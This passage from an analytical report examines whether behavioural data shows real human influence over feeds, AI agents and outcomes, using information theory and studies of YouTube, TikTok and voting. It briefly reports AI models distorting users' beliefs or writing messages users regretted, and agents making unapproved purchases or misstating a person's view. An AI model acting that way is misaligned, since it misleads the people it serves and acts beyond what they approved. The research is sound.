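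*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The paper also reports that some users regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, with one remarking that "it wasn't me". That regret is closer to a reflective preference than the rating is. However, the logs don't show how many others were content with their messages, because people rarely return to a chat to report how things turned out.

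Time spent can also mislead. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it is a reason not to treat long sessions as a sign of benefit.

### When an agent clicks, buys or rates

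Agents add records of actions that no person performed. The program that opened 300 pages to find someone a cheap flight, for example, would look to an airline like an unusually interested customer. Let X be what the person wants, R everything they have told the agent, and D what the agent does. If the agent knows about the person's wishes only through R, then

I(X;D) ≤ I(X;R)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. The agent's 300 page views can't contain more information about the person's wishes than the person gave it. If the agent then asks for approval, P, the total is

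I(X; R, D, P) = I(X;R) + I(X; P|R,D)

Choosing among three flights adds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Confirming a suggestion adds at most 0.29 bits if the person accepts 95 percent of such suggestions. R also includes preferences the agent remembers from earlier conversations. If the agent applies a remembered dislike of early flights to fifty bookings, the person has expressed that dislike only once.

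An analyst would need a record of what a person asked for and what they later approved before counting an agent's activity as that person's input.

| Agent's action | What the person may have contributed | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 300 pages | The request | The person's words, and a mark showing that software opened the pages |
| Buys a ticket | Limits on price and time, and a choice | The options shown, the one approved, and any cancellation |
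| Rates a hotel | An opinion of the stay | The opinion as the person gave it, before the agent rewrote it |
| Submits a public comment | A position | The draft the person read, their changes, and their approval |

Approval is weak evidence of what a person wants if they couldn't see what they were approving. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, users gave good ratings to bookings that had failed. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who values a forest but is short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. The comment may misstate their view, but an official counting comments would still record it as theirs.

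The necessary records are also in different places. Google collects both the requests people make to Gemini and the steps it takes to fulfill them, and it warns that Gemini may make purchases unexpectedly. A shop would record such a purchase as an ordinary sale. An analyst who has only the shop's log but knows that an agent was involved should not count the page views as separate preferences, and should treat the purchase as unconfirmed until there is evidence that the customer approved it.

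## Why totals of behavioral data overstate human influence

The hour of video may carry about 24 bits about the viewer's interests, but the log would be the same size whether the platform acted on that information, ignored it or used it to keep the viewer watching.

### The most that data can pass on

Let X be what a person endorses, Y the record of their behavior, and Z an outcome, such as what their feed shows next week. If the person's preferences can affect the outcome only through the record, the data-processing inequality that limits what an AI agent's actions can reveal applies here too:

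I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

To prove it, add up what the record and the outcome together reveal about X, in two different orders:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Here, X is what the person endorses, Y is the behavioral record, and Z is the outcome an algorithm computes from that record. Once the whole record is known, the outcome reveals nothing more about X, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The chain rule then gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Because I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y). The algorithm can therefore lose information about preferences but can't add any. The size of the record doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger record raises the limit, I(X;Y), only if it reveals more about what the person endorses.

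The limit applies at every step between the person and the outcome. Suppose the feed responds to our viewer only through a model's predictions, and those predictions carry 24 bits about which of the 200 clips matched the viewer's interests. The next hour's feed can then carry at most 24 bits about those matches. Choosing each of that feed's 200 clips from 1,000 candidates could take 200 × log₂ 1,000, or about 2,000 bits. Nearly 99 percent of that information would have to come from something else, such as which clips were available, what other people watched or what the company wanted to promote.

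The inequality limits how closely outcomes can follow preferences, but it doesn't measure how much those outcomes matter. A single bit can decide whether a town keeps its hospital. The inequality also covers only influence through behavioral data, and people can influence a platform in other ways, such as canceling a subscription, voting or going to court. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram introduced the opt-out as the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms.

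People's preferences can match outcomes without influencing them, because an advertising campaign can shape both. Finding out whether people have any influence requires an experiment.

### Testing whether requests change the feed

Researchers can test for human influence by changing what people ask for, which is easier than changing what they want, and seeing whether the outcome changes when everything else stays the same. Feedback buttons suit this test because each press is a clear request.

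In *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested how well YouTube's controls stop unwanted recommendations. A browser extension gave 22,722 volunteers a "Stop Recommending" button that sent their requests through one of these controls, assigned to each person at random. The researchers measured how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to the ones people had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of these recommendations, removing a video from the viewing history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent, and "Not interested" 11 percent.

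Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a much better result from the same button in August 2022. Each of their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one subject, then tried a single method of removing that subject from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the subject's videos from the homepage on average. It had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, but watching the 40 videos had not changed those much either.

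The two studies tested the button under different conditions. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly on one subject and watched nothing more about that subject. Mozilla's volunteers could reject any video, keep watching similar ones and use YouTube's other buttons. The 88 percent figure therefore shows what the button could do when no other viewing behavior contradicted it, while the 11 percent figure is probably closer to what ordinary users experienced. YouTube may have changed its system since then.

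People also have to know that a control exists to use it. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44 percent had not heard of the "Not interested" button. An analyst therefore can't assume that someone who didn't press it was satisfied.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) designed a more controlled test of TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They recorded the data one account sent to TikTok while it played cooking videos, then replayed that data from new accounts. This gave them several accounts with the same history, which they could treat differently. The table gives their percentages as the number of cooking videos in the next 200.

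| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 61 |
| Skipped them | 32 |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 9 or 10 |

Pressing the button about ten times per account brought the feed close to that of an account with no history of watching cooking videos. But the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to reach it.

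The researchers then tested how long the effect lasted, with five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching. The subject returned in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped the videos, meaning that the account saw significantly more of it than a matching account that kept skipping. It returned in 5 of 15 runs for accounts that had pressed "Not interested".

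A feed should respond if someone changes their mind, but a person trying to quit betting who watches a few betting videos in a weak moment would produce the same log. In those five runs, recent viewing outweighed an earlier request, and TikTok could not determine from the log which of the two the person would endorse. Kaplan and colleagues caution that real users also like, share and follow, and may be less persistent than a program, so these rates may not apply to them.

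Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes a milder version of the same conflict. Someone reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results, and the feed may keep showing posts about it after the results turn out to be reassuring. On October 13, 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that accept requests in people's own words, but it combines those requests with the signals it already uses. Trattner asks what happens when a request conflicts with what the person does next. Published descriptions of such controls don't cover this, but a test with cloned accounts could show it.

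A control could also have no effect. *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a New York lawsuit alleges TikTok gave some minors safety features that didn't work, as part of experiments on engagement and advertising revenue. TikTok disputes the allegations. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reports that senators had already questioned the company about a test that held back a safety feature. If the allegations are true, TikTok's logs contain deliberate requests from young people that had no influence on what they saw.

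### Feeds that follow people's requests

Some researchers have built feeds that are certain to respond to users' settings. In the second experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 250 people used sliders to choose which of 19 values they wanted more or less of in their X feeds. Each slider set a weight between −1 and 1, and a language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. A program multiplied each rating by its weight, added up the results for each post and put the posts with the highest totals first.

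The sliders alone determined the order of posts, apart from ties, but people often couldn't recognize their effect. When people saw their own feed next to X's, without labels, they identified theirs in 63.4 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the first experiment, 141 people looked for the effect of a single value and were right 76.1 percent of the time. These rates amount to about 0.05 and 0.21 bits per comparison, out of a possible 1.

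People can therefore control a feed without being able to tell that they do. They may also fail to notice when a control stops working, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for an experiment. The sliders also had limited effect, because the program could only reorder about 210 posts that X had already selected.

Other systems carry out people's requests by imitating their behavior. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets people write what they want to see more of or avoid. When the feed drifts from these preferences, Compass searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. It also directly inserts wanted videos and hides unwanted ones.

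Over ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a manual version that adjusted the feed only when they added a preference or noticed a problem and pressed a button. Videos that matched what people had asked for made up 49.3 percent of the feed with Compass and 20.3 percent with the manual version. The manual group pressed the button less than twice each on average, and one participant forgot that the system existed. The participants were young people whom the researchers knew or reached by word of mouth, and some of the improvement came from videos that Compass inserted without YouTube's algorithm. Still, much of the difference seems to come from the manual version's reliance on people to keep asking.

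YouTube would record the simulated views and likes as ordinary engagement, although no person watched anything. Like an AI agent's page views, they add no information about what the person wants beyond the original request, but they did increase the person's influence by carrying out that request.

### Data that help others steer people

Data about a person can also give others more control over that person. A result from physics helps explain why. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about the state of the system it controls. Write S for the system's state before the controller acts and C for the controller's choice of action. If the controller acts without observing the system, it can remove at most ΔH_open bits of uncertainty about where the system ends up. If it observes first, the most it can remove satisfies

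ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(S;C)

Observing the system removes I(S;C) bits of uncertainty, and acting on the system afterward can't remove more than the best action could have removed without observing it. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one bit of control.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. Without information about the lamp's state, the controller can't make the lamp more likely to end up off. A perfect sensor provides one bit of information, which lets the controller turn the lamp off every time and so removes one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is right 89 percent of the time provides half a bit of information. The lamp then ends up off 89 percent of the time, which removes half a bit of uncertainty.

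Touchette and Lloyd wrote about physical systems, so applying their result to people is an inference. But the mathematics requires only probabilities, and a platform can be the controller. Suppose that at 11 p.m. half of an app's viewers are about to leave. A pop-up promising one more episode would keep them watching but annoy the other half into leaving. If the platform shows it to everyone or to no one, it loses half of its audience. If it can use data from people's phones to predict correctly in 89 percent of cases whether a viewer is about to leave, it can keep 89 percent of its audience.

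The platform might be able to steer these viewers by knowing when they usually plug in their phones, even if it doesn't know what they want for themselves. Here, S is any condition that affects what a person does next, including tiredness or loneliness, so a data stream that carries no information about preferences can still make someone easier to steer.

The result also suggests why a company might want a continuous stream of behavioral data even if most of it repeats what it already knows about a person's tastes. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action lets uncertainty grow by at least λ bits per step, the controller needs at least λ bits of new information per step to keep it from growing. Someone's taste in music may be the same next month, but a platform that wants to know whether they are about to leave has to keep checking.

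These are upper limits, and a platform reaches them only if its actions work. People may ignore the pop-up, for example. Touchette and Lloyd also treat reducing uncertainty as only part of what control requires. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other measures of how well a controller meets its goal.

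A platform could also use the same prediction to help tired viewers by suggesting that they go to bed. Data can increase either people's influence over a platform or the platform's control over them, so the amount of data doesn't indicate which has happened.

### Attitudes can shift while viewing time barely moves

Tracking engagement may not detect steering. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to keep their normal feeds or have one of five programs change them. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two programs moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language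 model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The fifth added news from credible sources.

| Outcome | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gap between warmth toward own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |

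The three changes in time add up to 15 seconds less a day. Over the same period, the gap in warmth shrank by as much as it typically grows in two and a half years. Someone who saw only the time figures would have concluded that the new feeds barely affected people.

The effect on attitudes was small, at 0.027 standard deviations on the researchers' broader index of polarization. They found no significant change in empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Far fewer people answered the last survey than the first, although the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed from the rest. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

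The researchers chose the direction of the change, toward less hostility between parties. That may be a good thing, but the participants had not asked for it, and they reported slightly worse experiences. Most of the programs evaluated posts by their content rather than by who was reading, so they relied little on personal information. The experiment shows that a feed can shift attitudes even when its controller knows little about each person. It doesn't test how much more a platform could shift them with detailed profiles.

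### The video hour and the ballot

The report began with a vote for one of eight candidates, which carries 3 bits. The hour of video can now stand beside it.

| | An hour of video | A vote among eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bits | 3.2 million | 3 |
| Preference content | About 24 bits | At most 3 bits |
| What it helps decide | Some of what one viewer sees next | Who takes office |
| Who sets the rules | The company, which can change them at any time | Election law, before anyone votes |

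The hour is about a million times larger than the vote in raw bits, but only 8 times larger in preference content. Even 8 may be too high, because under less favorable assumptions the hour's preference content falls from 24 bits to as few as 2.4.

Viewing still sends more bits than voting, though. Someone who watches for an hour every day between elections four years apart would send about 35,000 bits by the same calculation, even if much of the data repeats. The vote may carry fewer than 3 bits, since many people vote for the same party every time and others vote tactically. Voters, like viewers, can choose only from what they are shown, and someone else picked the eight names.

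The larger difference is in their effects. If a tenth of voters switched from the winner to the runner-up, a different person would usually take office. If a tenth of viewers decided on reflection that they wanted to see fewer political quarrels but kept swiping as before, their feeds would stay the same. The company could learn this from a survey and still do nothing, whereas election officials can't ignore a count showing that more people voted for the runner-up.

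Even in an election, the number of bits matters less than what they describe and how officials count them. Suppose 800 voters each divide 1 unit of value among eight candidates. Candidate A wins with 102 votes, all from people who like the eight almost equally. Candidate B gets 101 votes, all from people who value only B. The other 597 voters split their votes among the remaining six candidates, none of whom gets more than 100, but each of these voters gives about half a unit to their favorite and almost as much to B. In total, A is worth about 13 units to the voters, and B is worth about 412.

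One extra bit from each voter would fix this. Each would also report whether their favorite was worth more than 0.35 units to them. If officials counted a yes as 1 point and a no as 0.35, B would get 101 points and A would get 36.

Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, worked out how much such bits can help in general. They calculated the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's value to the winner's. With m candidates and an ordinary vote, which takes log₂ m bits, this ratio can grow in proportion to m². The extra bit slows the growth to m√m. A full ranking of eight candidates takes about 15 bits, but with rankings the ratio can still grow in proportion to m² unless the winner is chosen with some randomness. If voters report roughly how much they value each candidate, the ratio stays below a fixed number however many candidates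 there are, and the number of bits needed is proportional to m log₂ log₂ m.

These guarantees cover the worst case and assume that people answer honestly. Real elections rarely turn out as badly as the one above. But a method that uses four well-chosen bits can have a better guarantee than one that uses fifteen. Picking a candidate at random, which takes no bits from voters, has a better guarantee on average than an ordinary vote.

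### Adding a sensor to the total

Suppose an agency publishes an index of human influence that adds up the raw bits people send. Our viewer puts on a wristband that measures their pulse 25 times a second, at 16 bits a reading. The platform stores the readings but never uses them, yet they add 25 × 16 × 3,600 = 1.44 million bits an hour to the index.

| Measure | Without the wristband | With it |
|---|---|---|
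| Raw bits | 3.2 million | 4.64 million |
| Preference content | 24 bits | 24 bits, or more if the pulse reveals enjoyment |
| How much the feed depends on what the viewer wants | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The index rises by 45 percent, although no outcome depends more on the viewer or anyone else than before. Measuring preference content instead would remove most of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. If the viewer's pulse shows enjoyment that the swipes didn't, preference content also rises, even though the platform ignores the new information.

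Suppose the company then starts using the readings to show advertisements when the viewer is most excitable. The outcome now depends on the viewer's pulse, but not on anything the viewer endorses. The agency's index counts this as human influence, even though the company has become better at steering the viewer.

A sounder index would use experimental results, such as how much feeds change when randomly chosen users ask for less of a subject, and whether the change lasts. It wouldn't rise just because someone added a sensor. But it would be far more expensive to produce than a total, and it would cover only the outcomes somebody thought to test.

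### Needs that people can't put into words

A defender of behavioral data can point out that people often don't know what they want until they see it, or can't explain it. Planners sometimes wait to see where walkers wear a track across a lawn before paving a path. The track is better evidence than a survey because people chose their routes freely and had to walk them. For an infant or a patient who can't speak, behavior may be the only evidence of what they want.

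Barua and colleagues found something similar with Compass, which suggests new preferences based on what people watch, like and dislike. Participants added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, and many wrote preferences in response to something they had just seen. They might never have expressed some of these preferences without the behavioral data.

The objection succeeds here because people could accept or reject each suggestion. *CLEAR* (2026) shows why that step matters, using a recommender that shows people the interests it has inferred and lets them correct the list. Forty-one percent of rejections were because people had viewed the content without being interested in it, and 29 percent were because the interest had passed. These are shares of the rejections, so they don't show how often the recommender was wrong.

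People also influenced the paved path, because the planners put it where they walked. Recording every footstep in high-definition video would produce far more data without giving the walkers any more say in where the path went.

### Markets that respond to behavior

Markets seem to show that people's behavior can steer a large system without anyone asking them to vote, answer surveys or reflect on their values. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn money by supplying it.

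This is the strongest objection to dismissing behavioral data, and it is right for many purchases. If 30 of a café's 100 regulars stop coming, the café loses close to a third of its income. Each customer has conveyed only about one bit of information, but the owner has to take notice. The customers' influence comes from their money and their ability to go elsewhere, and it would be the same if the café recorded only its daily takings.

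A free video feed is different because advertisers pay for it. Viewers still matter to the company, since advertisers are paying for an audience, but the company loses income when people leave, not when they stay and regret it. If their friends are all on the app, they may find leaving worse than staying.

Purchases also influence the economy only while people have money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI takes over that work, people's share of spending could fall even while their total spending rises. They might browse, click and buy as much as they do now, so the total of behavioral data would not show that companies were making more and more of their decisions to suit other customers.

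### Small effects across billions of people

Stray and colleagues argue that their feeds' tiny effect on each person can matter a great deal if it applies to everyone. The feeds shifted attitudes by 1.5 points, compared with an average of 5.4 for other attempts to reduce hostility between parties. But most of those attempts consist of a single session that reaches few people, and the effect may soon wear off. A platform could change its ranking for all of its users and leave the change in place. The researchers expect the effect would then be larger, since less hostile users would share less hostile posts and authors would adapt. Their experiment couldn't test that, but the argument is reasonable. However, the influence it describes is that of platforms on people, and it would belong to whoever controls the ranking.

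But weak signals from many people can settle a question that no single person's data could. Suppose 55 percent of a platform's users want fewer political quarrels, and each user's clicks match what that user wants only 51 percent of the time. The clicks of about 50.1 percent of users would then point to fewer quarrels. With a thousand users, that majority would be too small to detect. With a million, it would show up about 98 percent of the time, and with ten million, almost always.

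This gives people influence only if the company acts on the answer and the errors are independent. A new layout that made quarrels slightly easier to click on could reverse the result, however many people the company counted. The total also doesn't measure how much people decided. At 51 percent accuracy, each user's clicks carry about 0.0003 bits about that user's own wish, so ten million users supply nearly 3,000 bits. But the company's decision whether to show fewer quarrels is a single yes or no, so it can carry at most 1 bit about what they all wanted.
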